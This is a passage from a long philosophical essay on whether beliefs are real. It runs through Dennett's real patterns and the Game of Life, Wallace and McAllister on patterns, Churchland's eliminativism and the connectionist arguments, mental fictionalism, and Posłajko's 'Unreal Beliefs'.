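- if exactly three are on, the cell is on at the next tick;
- otherwise, the cell is off at the next tick.

Suppose three cells in a row are on and all others are off. The middle cell has two neighbours on, so it stays on. Each end cell has only one, so it goes off. The cells directly above and below the middle one have three, so they come on. The row has become a column, and at the next tick it becomes a row again.

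A glider is a group of five cells that returns to its original shape every four ticks, one cell further along a diagonal. After eight ticks it consists of entirely different cells. People watching the screen see gliders travel and see shapes called eaters destroy them, although no cell ever moves. Someone can predict the future of the grid perfectly by applying the rule to every cell, without thinking of gliders. Thinking in terms of gliders is much faster but carries a small risk of error, because stray cells can break a glider up.

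Enough gliders and eaters can form a computer that runs any program, including one that plays chess against itself. The writer William Poundstone estimated that a self-reproducing machine containing such a computer would take about ten trillion cells. With cells a millimetre wide, the screen would be three kilometres across. A viewer far enough away to see the whole machine would see only a haze.

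A viewer who guessed that the haze was playing chess could work out White's best move in her head and then predict which stream of gliders would represent it. She could be wrong, because the program might play badly or debris might drift in and break the machine. But otherwise she would have to calculate the state of trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

### From gliders to beliefs

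The viewer is taking what Dennett called the intentional stance. She treats the thing as having beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do what makes sense given them. We do the same with people. If someone throws a brick at a man, anyone can predict that he will duck, because he sees the brick and doesn't want it to hit him. Nobody could predict this by tracing light into his eyes and signals from nerve to nerve. Dennett argued that such predictions could not succeed so often unless there were a pattern in what people do, and that talk of beliefs describes this pattern.

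A neat pattern in behaviour need not come from an equally neat process in the brain. The bars came from a program that printed perfect bars and then spoiled them, but Dennett showed that bars can also come from a process that contains no sharp bars at any stage. He scattered black dots most densely around five positions, then repeatedly picked three dots in a vertical line at random and gave all three the colour of the majority, which produced fairly sharp edges. He thought that beliefs similarly look more definite than what goes on in the brain because people express them in separate words. Behaviour can also come to follow sensible rules without any copy of the rules in the brain, as a bird's wing fits the principles of aerodynamics.

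Dennett held that beliefs still have effects on this view. A restaurant's "Free Lunch" sign will draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and the size of the crowd depends more on what passers-by take the sign to mean than on the colour of its letters. His argument is close to List and Menzies's idea that a cause is whatever makes the difference to an effect.

Dennett placed himself in the middle of five positions, which run from the most realist to the least:

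| Philosopher | Position |
|---|---|
| Jerry Fodor | Beliefs are real only if the pattern in behaviour comes from structures in the brain, written in a language of thought. |
| Donald Davidson | The pattern in behaviour is enough. Rival descriptions of it are like Fahrenheit and Celsius. |
| Dennett | The pattern in behaviour is enough, but two conflicting patterns can be equally real. |
| Richard Rorty | The pattern is only in the eyes of the people who see it. |
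| Paul Churchland | There are no beliefs, and neuroscience will find a much better pattern. |

Against Rorty, Dennett pointed out that astrologers also agree on patterns, but that people have got rich only by selling these patterns, never by betting on them. Against Churchland, he argued that a more accurate description of the brain might be so long that it hardly improved on listing every dot. He called his own position mild realism. He claimed that Fodor and Churchland had both gone far beyond the evidence, but not that he had refuted them.

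### Two people who bet on different patterns

Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on the next dot in a long series. Jones bets on plain bars and expects to lose fairly often. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, and his complicated rule is wrong only 5 per cent of the time. Brown says his pattern is more real. Jones replies that he is getting just as rich, because his simple rule lets him place more bets. Dennett thinks both patterns are real.

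The test still lets us compare the two rules. Suppose Jones's rule is wrong 25 per cent of the time. Over 900 dots, listing his exceptions takes about 730 bits and listing Brown's takes about 258, so Brown has the shorter description unless his rule is at least 472 bits longer than Jones's. Which description is shorter is a matter of fact, but which rule is better to use also depends on how quickly they have to bet and how much a mistake costs.

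This is harder to accept when the pattern is a person. Suppose Brown and Jones each describe what Ella believes and wants. Their descriptions mostly agree, and both predict her behaviour well. When they disagree, sometimes Brown is right and sometimes Jones is, and neither can find a pattern in his mistakes that would help him improve. In Dennett's starkest version, Brown predicts that Ella will kill herself and Jones predicts that she won't. Even if she does, Jones can count this as noise, just as Brown did when he was wrong about whether she would order steak or lobster. Dennett concludes that there may be no deeper fact about which of them had described her real beliefs. Davidson's comparison with temperature scales doesn't cover this case, because using Fahrenheit rather than Celsius doesn't change anyone's predictions about the weather.

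There are still many facts about what Ella believes. Two interpretations that both predict her well will agree about most things, and Dennett accepts that an interpretation can be simply wrong. Someone who insists that Ella did not believe a gun was loaded might have to say that she mistook the bullets for foil-wrapped chocolates, and then invent a reason for that mistake too. The questions that remain unsettled may be no stranger than some everyday ones. For example, if a man says he trusts his brother but always counts the change when his brother has been shopping, there may be no answer to whether he really trusts him.

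A decision seems different. Dennett admits that in Ella's last seconds the evidence would shift sharply towards Brown. He replies that nobody could have predicted this without examining the details of how her brain and body work, which Brown and Jones both ignore to keep prediction practical. But that looks like a reason to examine those details rather than to deny that they could settle the question.

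Silent thoughts are also a difficulty for Dennett's account. The woman at the water's edge may think that the sea is cold and behave exactly as she would have without the thought. Her behaviour then contains no pattern that could be this thought, although the speech decoders described earlier suggest that her motor cortex might. The account fits her standing belief about the sea better than it fits this single thought.

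### Water and molecules

Dennett left readers to decide whether his view was really a form of realism. Wallace (2024), in *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, argues that physicists already treat most of what they study as real patterns. His example is a sealed box of fluid, such as water. One description gives the position and velocity of each of about 10²⁴ molecules, using six numbers per molecule. Another describes a continuous fluid whose density, pressure and temperature vary smoothly, and physicists predict its flow with the Navier–Stokes equation. The molecular description includes no fluid, which raises the question of whether there is one in the box.

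One answer is that the fluid is just all the molecules together. Wallace objects that molecules are scattered through empty space while the fluid is continuous, and that physicists do not derive the theory of fluids by adding up molecules as parts of a whole. Another is that there are only molecules and the fluid is a convenient fiction.

Wallace argues that if water is a fiction because a deeper theory describes only molecules, then molecules are fictions too, because a deeper theory describes only electrons and nuclei. Electrons and nuclei in turn depend on quantum fields, and our best theory of those fields approximates something nobody has yet found. Physicists generally expect even space and time to depend on something deeper. By this reasoning, everything in every well-tested theory is a fiction, including physicists and their experiments.

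Wallace instead proposes what he calls Dennett's criterion. Under this criterion, a large-scale thing is a pattern in smaller things, and whether it is real depends on how well theories that include it explain and predict. Water counts as real because nobody could explain or calculate how it flows without the theory of fluids.

This is a good reply to anyone who denies that thoughts are real just because they aren't fundamental, but it doesn't show that the case for beliefs is as strong as the case for water. Physicists have derived much of the theory of fluids from the theory of molecules, and in many cases they have correctly calculated a fluid's viscosity. Nobody has derived the psychology of belief from neuroscience, and Wallace accepts that only fragments of such a derivation exist. Churchland could agree with everything Wallace says about water and still hold that the theory of beliefs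 is false.

Wallace also admits that the criterion leaves questions open. One is what "real" adds, since mere patterns exist too. If it adds only that a pattern is useful to talk about, the view is hard to distinguish from the view that water is a convenient fiction. Another is which standard to use for real patterns. Supporters may choose different ones, such as explanatory power or compressibility, and it is hard to see what would settle the disagreement.

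He avoids the problem by not treating a physical theory as a list of what exists. Theories in physics are mathematical, and talk of objects is our attempt to put the mathematics into words. The equations for molecules lead approximately to the Navier–Stokes equation. This is a mathematical fact and doesn't depend on convenience, but which objects we mention is partly a matter of convenience and varies with scale. We speak of molecules at small scales and water at large ones. Philosophers call this scale-relative ontology. In an example from Ladyman in *Patterns All The Way Up*, the best vacuum made in a laboratory is denser than some of what astronomers call gas.

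On this view, beliefs exist at the scale of people and conversations. They can be real even though they don't appear in a description of single neurons, just as water is real but doesn't appear in a description of single molecules. Wallace says that people clearly have beliefs, but he is tentative about applying his account outside physics because psychology is much less mathematical.

### Whether every pattern is real

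Wallace and Ladyman were writing for the essay collection *Dennett's Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026). Its co-editor Tyler Millhouse says in a University of Arizona interview, *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), that Dennett had planned to answer every chapter but died before he could.

McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, argues that nothing separates real patterns from the rest, because we can find any pattern in any data if we count whatever is left over as noise. Scientists often find several patterns in the same data, each with its own cause. Sea level, for example, is about 20 kilometres higher at the equator than at the poles because the Earth spins. It is also about 150 metres higher around Iceland than around Sri Lanka because gravity is uneven, and 20 centimetres higher at one end of the Panama Canal than at the other because of things like tides,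 currents and winds. An oceanographer who studies one of these patterns treats the others as noise. McAllister concludes that every pattern in data is evidence of some structure in the world.

McAllister considers two tests that might rule some patterns out. The first is whether the pattern compresses the data. Suppose a real cause produces one pattern in an experiment, and another pattern is there by accident. By changing the other causes at work, we could produce new data that the accidental pattern compresses better, so compression is not a reliable guide to causes. The second test is whether the pattern continues in new data. McAllister replies that a poor fit only shows that the pattern is noisier than we thought, and that any limit on noise would be arbitrary.

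He seems right about causes, but Dennett need not disagree. A cause can affect data that are too noisy to show it, just as a woman may still be talking when traffic drowns out her voice. The limit on noise is not always arbitrary, though, because when half the dots are wrong, the rule for the bars doesn't help predict the next dot.

Requiring compression also rules out many supposed patterns, because there are far fewer short descriptions than pictures. Of all possible pictures of 900 dots, fewer than one in a thousand have a description that saves more than ten bits. If we call an arbitrary jumble of dots a pattern, describing the jumble and then the remainder will almost always take longer than listing the picture dot by dot.

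However, as Suñé and Martínez point out in *Real patterns and indispensability*, the test only shows that data contain some pattern. It doesn't determine which patterns to count, and several may carry the same information. In 2007, Ladyman and Don Ross tried to exclude redundant patterns by adding a rule that, roughly, a real pattern must carry information that no more economical pattern carries. Suñé and Martínez argue that the rule as stated doesn't exclude them, and propose counting a pattern only if we would lose information about the data by ignoring it. McAllister objects that Ladyman and Ross's rule leaves only one real pattern in each set of data, although several causes may contribute to the data, as they do in data about the sea.

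A rule that redundant patterns aren't real might count against beliefs if a full description of someone's brain already predicted everything she did. Wallace, following Dennett, replies that alien scientists who could predict people atom by atom would still be missing something if they didn't know there was a much simpler way to predict them.

Ladyman also thinks the Game of Life is misleading, because its patterns appear in only one kind of data, the cells, whereas scientists usually accept that something is real when independent kinds of evidence point to it. The last sceptics about atoms accepted them when independent methods of counting them gave matching results. By this standard, the evidence that a woman really believes the sea is cold is fairly good if the belief shows in what she says, what she packs and how long she stays in the water. It would be better if brain recordings also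 gave an independent sign of the belief. Someone who starts from behaviour therefore has a reason to look inside the head as well, without insisting, as Fodor did, that there must be sentences there.

### How much depends on the observer

The length of a description depends on the language we use. Someone could design a programming language in which a single letter prints one particular jumble of 900 dots, and the jumble would then be easy to compress. Suñé and Martínez accept the standard reply that this makes little difference if the language is simple enough. A single letter can print the jumble only because the designer built the jumble into the language, much as the person who named a picture "F" stored the picture in the list of names.

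With a complicated enough interpretation, we could also read a game of chess into almost any arrangement of cells, or a belief into almost any behaviour. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Millhouse proposed in *Really Real Patterns* (2021) that the more complex the interpretation a pattern requires, the less real it is likely to be. His example of a spurious pattern comes from researchers who scanned a dead salmon's brain and found a signal that correlated with taking another's perspective. They did this to warn neuroscientists against reading too much into their data. Millhouse's proposal would also count against the story about the chocolates in foil, which needs a new excuse at every step.

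Observers also have to decide how much accuracy to give up for simplicity. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest*, shows how to put a number on this choice, using the digits 0110111001101110. He counts the digits in each rule, ignores the words "repeat" and "times", and adds one bit for every digit the rule gets wrong:

- "Repeat 01 eight times" costs 2 bits plus 10 for errors, or 12.
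- "Repeat 01101111 twice" costs 8 bits plus 2 for errors, or 10.
- Listing all the digits costs 16 bits, with no errors.

The second rule is the best of these, though repeating 01101110 twice would cost only 8 bits, because it makes no mistakes.

Gładziejewski argues that brains make a similar trade. According to a theory known as predictive processing, the brain has a model of what causes the signals from the senses, uses it to predict those signals, and adjusts the model when the predictions fail. In an ideal code, the length of a description is minus the logarithm of its probability, so

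length of model + length of data given the model = −log P(model) − log P(data | model).

This total description length is smallest when P(model) × P(data | model) is largest, which by Bayes's theorem is when the model is most probable given the data. So a brain that looks for the most probable explanation of its signals is also looking for the shortest description of them. The needs of a person or a species still influence which models the brain uses, but nobody can simply decide that a pattern is there.

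According to Gładziejewski, the things we perceive are patterns in the signals from our senses. A brain in a vat that received the same signals as yours would find the same patterns, and he accepts that a door in its world would be as real as your door. The same reasoning is harder to accept for other minds. It would mean that a friend the brain seemed to meet had beliefs as real as a real friend's, even if the signals came from a recording that happened to fit the conversation. Dennett's account doesn't have this consequence, because he looks for the pattern in what the believer does and would do, and a recording, unlike a real friend, could not have answered questions that were never asked.

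## The case for eliminating beliefs

Dennett thought that beliefs are real because people predict one another so well by talking about them. Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, agreed that the predictions are often remarkably good, but argued that there are probably no beliefs. His argument has five steps:

1. Folk psychology, the everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, desires and feelings, is a theory. Beliefs are among its posits, the things that people suppose to exist because they would explain what happens.
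2. Folk psychology leaves much of mental life unexplained, has hardly improved since ancient Greece, and does not fit the sciences of the brain.
3. A theory with this record is probably too badly wrong for neuroscience to reduce, so neuroscience will replace it.
4. The posits of a theory as wrong as that do not exist.
5. Therefore there are probably no beliefs.

Churchland called folk psychology "quite probably" false, but insisted only that people take its elimination seriously as a possibility.

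### Laws about hopes and fears

Physics contains laws such as this one: if a body has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, it accelerates at *f*/*m*. Churchland found laws of the same form in what everybody knows about people:

- If someone fears that *p*, she wants it not to be the case that *p*.
- If someone hopes that *p* and discovers that *p*, she is pleased that *p*.
- If someone believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then she believes that *q*, unless she is confused or distracted.

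Numbers replace *m* and *f*, and propositions, such as *the sea is cold*, replace *p* and *q*. Churchland thought this was the only difference in structure.

If Churchland is right, beliefs are part of a theory that people use to explain behaviour, and nobody observes them. A man who decides that his sister thinks the shops are shut is adopting a hypothesis to explain why she hasn't left the house. On this view, people also apply the theory to themselves, so their certainty that they have beliefs does not prove that they have any. Churchland compared them to people who were once certain that they could see the sphere of the stars turn each day.

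Some philosophers deny that we use a theory to predict what other people will do. They think we imagine ourselves in the other person's position and see what we would decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* points out that even if this is right, beliefs might not exist. We would still have a concept of belief, and perhaps nothing meets the conditions it sets. We can deny that cherubs exist, for example, even though they aren't part of any scientific theory.

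### What folk psychology leaves out

Churchland listed things that folk psychology's talk of beliefs and desires does little to explain. They include why we spend a third of our lives asleep, how people catch a ball on the run, how they see depth although the image on each retina is flat, and how they find the right memory in an instant. He also listed mental illness and differences in intelligence and imagination. He thought folk psychology explained learning especially badly. Babies and animals learn without language, and people have to learn how to form and store beliefs, so learning can't consist entirely of storing them.

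He thought the history looked no better. People once explained the wind by its anger and the moon by its jealousy, but have since given up such explanations for everything except human beings and the higher animals. He thought we still explain their behaviour hardly any better than Sophocles did. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary biology and neuroscience had grown into one connected account of human beings, and beliefs had no place in it. Explaining people by their beliefs reminded him of how alchemy must have looked as chemistry took shape.

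The list of failures is weaker evidence than its length suggests. Terence Horgan and James Woodward replied in 1985 that a theory can leave things unexplained without being false. Failing to explain earthquakes, for example, doesn't count against the theory of tides. A theory that has stagnated is also hard to distinguish from one that was right early on about a narrow range of things. Audiences still understand that Sophocles's Oedipus married Jocasta because he didn't know she was his mother. The poor fit with neuroscience is a more serious problem, but neuroscientists in 1981 could say little about how any brain stores what it has learned. The lack of a reduction was therefore weak evidence that there would never be one, and Churchland himself did not rule one out.

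Functionalists reply that beliefs are functional states, so nobody should expect them to match kinds of nerve activity. Churchland answered with an example from alchemy. Alchemists explained why metals shine and melt by a spirit called mercury. Suppose an alchemist had met the new chemistry by saying that being "ensouled by mercury" was only a functional state, the state of anything that shines, melts when heated and so on. Chemists could not have refuted him, but alchemy would still have been a terrible theory. A functional definition therefore leaves open whether a theory is good or bad, and we still have to find out whether the laws about beliefs are better than the alchemists' laws about spirits.

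### A network trained on dogs, cats and fish

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, looked for a more precise mismatch. They argued that if human memory works like a certain kind of artificial neural network, there are no beliefs, but they thought it was too early to tell whether memory works that way.

Ramsey, Stich and Garon began with the ordinary assumption that a belief is a separate state with a content, which can have an effect on one occasion and none on another. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears a butler say that he spent the evening at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau has long believed that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs. Either belief would be enough for him to infer that the butler is lying. He may have used one or both, and we assume that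 there is a fact about which he used.

Their first network, Network A, had 16 input units, four hidden units in the middle and one output unit, with connections of various strengths between them. A string of 16 ones and zeros stood for a sentence such as "Dogs have fur". An output near 1 meant "true" and one near 0 meant "false". An algorithm adjusted the strengths of the connections until the output was above 0.9 for all ten true sentences in the training set and below 0.1 for all six false ones, such as "Fish have legs". The network then gave the right output for sentences outside the training set, such as "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales".

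No part of this network stores only the information that dogs have fur. Each connection helps produce the right output for many sentences, and each sentence depends on many connections. Ramsey and colleagues concluded that it makes no sense to ask whether one stored proposition, rather than another, caused a particular output. If Clouseau's memory worked this way, there would be no fact about whether he used his belief about the hotel or the one about the train.

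They then trained Network B on the same sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs". The connections in Network B differed from those in Network A throughout, whereas adding a sentence to a written list leaves the other lines unchanged. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but Ramsey and colleagues could find no shared feature of their units and connections that would support generalisations about both. By this reasoning, people who believe that dogs have fur would have even less in common than pieces of jade.

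Each sentence given to Network A produced its own pattern of activity in the hidden units. For "Dogs have fur", the units' values were 21, 75, 73 and 12. Such a pattern could perhaps be an episode of thinking, but not a standing belief, because it lasts only as long as the input. The network's disposition to produce the pattern does last, but Ramsey and colleagues objected that it cannot be separated from the dispositions to produce all the others.

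They admitted that the network might store its sentences separately in some unnoticed way, which would seriously undermine their argument. In 1994 Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied that a sophisticated enough analysis can pick out which stored information the network is using. Engineers have since gone further with language models, which are vastly larger networks. By changing the weights in one part of a model, they can make it place a landmark in the wrong city while most of its other answers stay the same. The change often fails to carry over to related questions, such as which country the landmark is in, so it may not amount to a change of belief. But it suggests that one stored fact can be changed with little effect on others, even when many facts depend on the same connections.

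Experiments on false memories in mice suggest something similar about brains, because researchers could make the mice afraid of one box and not another.

The philosopher Andy Clark had another answer, which doesn't require finding separate states. Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, illustrates it with a man who sees a car crash and dials 999. He would not have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but he would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash caused the call, however his brain stores it. Stich objects that this fails for Clouseau. Suppose Clouseau used his belief about the train. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion, so the belief he used would not count as a cause. But such accounts have the same problem with any cause that has a backup, so this is no special reason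 to doubt that beliefs are causes.

### Planets and phlogiston

Even if folk psychology is badly wrong, beliefs may still exist. Astronomers before Copernicus were badly wrong about the planets, but Ramsey and colleagues say it would be a joke to conclude that the planets Ptolemy described do not exist. Other mistaken theories are about things that do not exist, such as phlogiston. One mistaken theory can even include both real and unreal things, such as the stars and the crystal sphere that was thought to carry them round the earth.

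To decide whether beliefs are more like the stars or the sphere, we seem to need an account of when a word in a false theory still refers to something. Philosophers have two main theories. One is the description theory, which Lewis applied to mental words. It holds that a word refers to whatever fits closely enough what people say about the thing. The standard for a close enough fit can't be too strict, because every current theory probably contains some mistakes. If a few mistakes were enough to make a theory's words refer to nothing, hardly anything that science describes would exist.

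On the causal-historical theory, a word refers to whatever people introduced it to name, even if those who later use the word are wrong about that thing. If the story of Jonah grew out of exaggerated tales about a real man, "Jonah" refers to that man, although he never spent three days inside a fish. William Lycan similarly expected "belief" to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if the state has only a few of the features that people ascribe to beliefs. But if the standard is this loose, it is hard to see how anybody could discover that beliefs do not exist. Ramsey and colleagues objected that phlogiston would exist too, because the word "phlogiston" would refer to oxygen.

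A year later, Stich no longer believed that the right theory of reference would settle the matter. Philosophers test these theories against people's intuitions about cases like Jonah's, so he thought a successful theory would only describe how people happen to judge. He also found that most people end up with no clear intuition when they imagine learning that one claim after another in a theory they accept is false, and keep asking whether its main term still refers to anything. He admitted that he lacked the data to prove this. If he is right, and folk psychology is as bad as Churchland thinks, "there are no beliefs" is neither true nor false.

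Stich added that a clear answer would not matter much. Words can be paired with things in many ways, and the pairing we call reference is a hodgepodge that people happen to find intuitive. Under a slightly different pairing, "believes that the sea is cold" might apply to plenty of people, even if it refers to nobody under the one we use.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers that the word "demon" plainly refers to nothing, and that we can know this without an agreed theory of reference. This seems right. Lewis had already accepted that "dephlogisticated air" might be a borderline case, but a few borderline cases do not make every case unclear. Whether "belief" is a clear case depends on how much of what people say about beliefs is true, and we cannot learn that from a theory of reference.

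### Meeting under the clock

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor and others argued that folk psychology predicts people so well because it is roughly right and beliefs really exist. For example, if two friends agree in March to meet under a station clock at noon on the first of June, each can predict where and when the other will arrive, to within a few metres and a few minutes.

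Eliminativists reply that a false theory can look successful, especially to people who grew up with it and overlook its failures. Ptolemy, for instance, predicted the positions of the planets fairly well by supposing that they moved on circles that do not exist. But he was right that there were planets, and his predictions would hardly have worked otherwise. An eliminativist therefore has to show that beliefs are like the circles rather than like the planets, not just that successful theories can contain mistakes.

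The friends' meeting is good evidence of a pattern in what people do, which is all Dennett requires for beliefs, but weaker evidence that each belief is a separate state in the brain. So if the argument from neural networks worked, it would threaten beliefs as Fodor, but not Dennett, understood them. Horgan, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have also argued that everyday talk of beliefs commits us to very little about the brain, which would make elimination possible but unlikely. *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture* adds a comparison with quantum physics, which does not vindicate our ordinary ideas about tables and chairs but does not imply that there are no tables and chairs.

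### Asserting that nobody believes anything

Some critics think that eliminativists refute themselves by asserting their view. People who sincerely assert something express a belief, so anyone who sincerely asserts that there are no beliefs has at least one. Lynne Rudder Baker made a well-known charge of this kind in *Saving Belief* (1988), where she argued that any attempt to find things out requires concepts such as belief.

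Eliminativists answer that "there are no beliefs" is not a contradiction, and would be true of a lifeless universe. Asserting it would prove it false only if assertions express beliefs, which is part of the theory in dispute. Paul Churchland borrowed a parallel from Patricia Churchland. In the seventeenth century, many people thought living things differed from dead ones because they contained a substance called vital spirit. They could have told anyone who denied this that if he were right, he would have no vital spirit, so he would be dead and his words would be meaningless noise. This argument would have failed, because he could have been alive for some other reason.

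The parallel counters the simple charge, but biologists can now explain what keeps people alive, and eliminativists have no comparable account of assertion. They need to say what distinguishes an assertion from a cough, or a good argument from a bad one, without mentioning what anybody thinks or means.

Paul Boghossian strengthened the charge that eliminativism refutes itself by arguing that the reasons for denying that mental states have content apply equally to sentences. If sentences have no content, they have no truth conditions, and an eliminativist cannot say that the sentence "people have beliefs" is false. Michael Devitt and Georges Rey replied that an eliminativist can reject theories of meaning based on truth conditions. They accepted that the eliminativist would then need another theory, and that it would be hard to devise, but thought this made eliminativism implausible rather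 than incoherent.

Churchland only speculated about what might replace beliefs. He pointed out that about 200 million nerve fibres join the two halves of a brain. By his estimate they can carry at least 200 million bits a second, compared with fewer than 500 for spoken English. If implants joined separate brains similarly, people might stop using language, and libraries would hold recordings of neural activity instead of books. But such a recording would help someone plan a swim only if it could be right or wrong about the sea, and it would then have something very like content.

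### Belief as a useful story

Joyce, in *Psychological fictionalism, and the threat of fictionalist suicide*, distinguishes the view that beliefs do not exist from the view that we should stop using the word "belief". Mental fictionalists doubt or deny that beliefs exist but want to keep the word because it is so useful. They treat talk of beliefs as a kind of storytelling.

Parent (2024), in *Ontology After Folk Psychology; or, Why Eliminativists Should Be Mental Fictionalists*, starts from the sentence "Santa Claus wears a red suit", which is true if it means that, according to folklore, he wears one. An eliminativist could likewise accept that, according to folk psychology, beliefs cause some actions. The woman at the water's edge does not appear in folk psychology, but Joyce points out that the star 66 Tauri does not appear in Einstein's physics either. Astronomers combine the theory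 with observations to work out how the sun bends that star's light. Similarly, we can combine folk psychology with the woman's shivering to work out what she believes according to folk psychology. Adam Toon compares belief ascription to a game of make-believe in which children say that a doll is crying, and Tamás Demeter treats belief ascription as metaphor.

Toon offers this as a description of what people already do when they talk about beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions this with the example of a lawyer who says that her client cannot have acted on the desires the prosecution describes, because desires are not real. Everyone would think this absurd, although by Toon's account they have been pretending all along. Parent avoids the objection by recommending a new way to understand such talk rather than describing how people already understand it.

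The charge of self-refutation then comes back, because pretending also seems to be a mental state. A child who pretends that her doll is crying knows that it isn't. If nobody knows or believes anything, there must be some other difference between her and a child who is simply mistaken. Toon tries to explain pretence as a social practice with rules, so the difference would be in what the children do. The child who is pretending rocks the doll and then drops it to go to lunch, while the mistaken child runs for help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether behaviour can account for everything about pretence.

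Parent tries to use neither meaning nor pretence. He supposes folk psychology is a list of sentences from which a computer program can derive others by formal rules. When we can't in practice avoid talking about beliefs, a sentence about them counts as true if the program can derive it. In other contexts the sentence keeps its ordinary meaning, and the eliminativist calls it false. To affirm a sentence is roughly to be disposed to utter it in the conditions that explain why people go on using it.

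Parent also has an answer to Boghossian. An eliminativist can say "there are neurons" without any prefix, but "there are beliefs" only with the prefix "according to folk psychology". This lets the eliminativist distinguish what exists from what does not without having to claim that either sentence represents the world.

Treating beliefs as a useful fiction may make eliminativism consistent, but it doesn't explain why the fiction is useful. People don't use stories about Santa Claus to plan meetings. If sentences about beliefs reliably help two friends meet under a clock, something about the friends presumably makes those sentences work, and Dennett would say that this something is their beliefs.

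### Why few philosophers now deny that there are beliefs

Joyce describes eliminativism as radical and fairly unpopular, and Lycan writes that no one "out-and-out accepts" it about beliefs and desires. Stich gave it up, and Egan (2009) thinks he was right to, though perhaps not for the right reasons. Rosenberg still defends it in *How to be an Eliminativist*. He argues that neuroscientists have strengthened the case by showing in detail how the brain produces behaviour, and that many philosophers resist it because they assume that brain states represent things.

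Eliminativism is unpopular partly because the argument for it relies on what a finished science of the mind will contain, and no such science exists. It is also unpopular because scientists often revise an old theory by keeping some of its posits and dropping others, as John Bickle and Patricia Churchland have both pointed out. The view that folk psychology will change in this way is called revisionary materialism.

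Other critics of folk psychology make a more limited claim. Paul Griffiths argues that psychologists should stop treating emotion as a single category, because sudden fear and lasting shame probably depend on very different mechanisms. Edouard Machery argues the same about concepts. Neither denies that people feel fear or shame. Someone who thinks beliefs exist but make a poor category can accept that the woman believes the sea is cold, and deny only that psychologists would learn much by grouping her with everyone else who believes it.

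## Beliefs that exist without being real

Krzysztof Posłajko, a philosopher in Kraków, also accepts that people have beliefs but doubts that psychologists can learn much by grouping believers together. In his book *Unreal Beliefs* (2024), he concludes that beliefs exist but are not real, using "real" to mean something other than "existing". In 2026 the journal *Studia Semiotyczne* published ten critical papers on the book, with a reply from Posłajko. Some of the critics share many of his views about belief but still object to calling beliefs unreal, so it takes care to tell which disagreements are about beliefs and which are about the word "real".

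### Valves, predators and heads of state

Posłajko follows the philosopher Amie Thomasson in thinking that questions about existence are easy. To find out whether beliefs exist, we only have to check whether anybody meets the ordinary conditions for having one. The woman at the water's edge says that the sea is cold and warns her brother about it, so she has a belief, and beliefs therefore exist. Posłajko can also say that he believes his own theory, which is awkward for eliminativists to say about theirs.

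Being real takes more. Posłajko borrows David Lewis's distinction between natural properties and arbitrary ones. Having an electric charge is a natural property. Being either a teaspoon or a bishop is an arbitrary one, though plenty of things have it. Many properties fall somewhere between these extremes, and Posłajko calls a property real if it is reasonably natural. Mölder, in *Belief*, lists the three signs he looks for:

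- the things that have the property are objectively alike;
- the property appears in causal explanations;
- it is related in the right way to more fundamental properties.

Posłajko thinks beliefs show none of these signs. To argue that people who share a belief are not alike, he imagines two people who believe that John F. Kennedy went to Harvard. One is an academic who studies American presidents, and the other is a distracted student who once read about Kennedy and happened to remember this. They probably differ in what they would say and do about Kennedy and in the mental processes behind it. Something makes it true that each of them has the belief, but Posłajko sees no reason to expect it to be the same thing in both cases.

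A functionalist could answer that the two people are both in states with the same role. In *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, his reply to the ten papers, Posłajko accepts that a role can define a natural kind but denies that every role does. Predators are animals that hunt other animals, but they seem to have much else in common, such as usually being scarcer than their prey. A valve is anything that controls a flow, and the valves in hearts and bicycle tyres share hardly anything else. Posłajko thinks people who believe the same thing are like valves in this respect.

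Posłajko also compares believers to heads of state. Some people really are heads of state, and diplomats have good reasons to keep track of who they are. But some heads of state have only ceremonial duties while others are nearly dictators, and he doubts that anyone will discover something surprising that is true of them all.

One of Posłajko's examples, taken from the philosopher Crispin Wright, is the belief that the sea is cold. One person with this belief refuses to bathe. Another plunges in because she likes cold water or wants to show fortitude. Posłajko concludes that very little follows from having the belief, except perhaps saying that the sea is cold or nodding when someone else says it.

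This example isn't enough to support Posłajko's conclusion. We can't predict which way a box will move just from knowing that a force of ten newtons pushes it to the left either, because other forces may be acting on it, yet force is as natural a property as any. Similarly, the belief might have a definite effect that depends on what else the person thinks and wants. Posłajko could reply that physicists can list the other forces and add them up, but nobody can do this with the rest of a person's mind.

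### Whether a belief gets anyone out of a chair

Posłajko also denies that beliefs cause what people do. Horowitz, in *Posłajko on Belief Similarities and Belief Causation*, sets out the argument, which assumes that the content of a belief depends partly on the believer's past. Two men might have brains in exactly the same state but have learned the name "Dr Lauben" by meeting different doctors. Each hears that Dr Lauben is at the door and gets up to open it. Their beliefs differ because they are about different people, but the same inner state makes both men get up. The announcement changed that inner state but could not change whom they had met years before. Posłajko concludes that the inner state causes the action, and that the belief, which also includes the link to the past, does not.

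Horowitz replies that this depends on how we choose to use the word "belief". We could just as well say that the inner state is the belief, and that the past only determines which belief it is. Similarly, a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but sunburn still hurts. An identical burn from a lamp would hurt just as much, so the sun's being the cause makes no difference to the pain. Likewise, a belief could get a man out of his chair even if it made no difference which of the two doctors the belief was about. Horowitz thinks no hidden fact could show which way of talking is correct.

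Posłajko generally answers such complaints by saying that his definitions capture what philosophers care about when they argue over beliefs, which is whether any state both has a content and causes behaviour. But on Horowitz's way of talking, the men's inner states do both. Posłajko needs the stronger claim that nobody ever acts because of what their belief is about. The story of the two doctors supports that claim only if the content of every belief depends on the past in this way.

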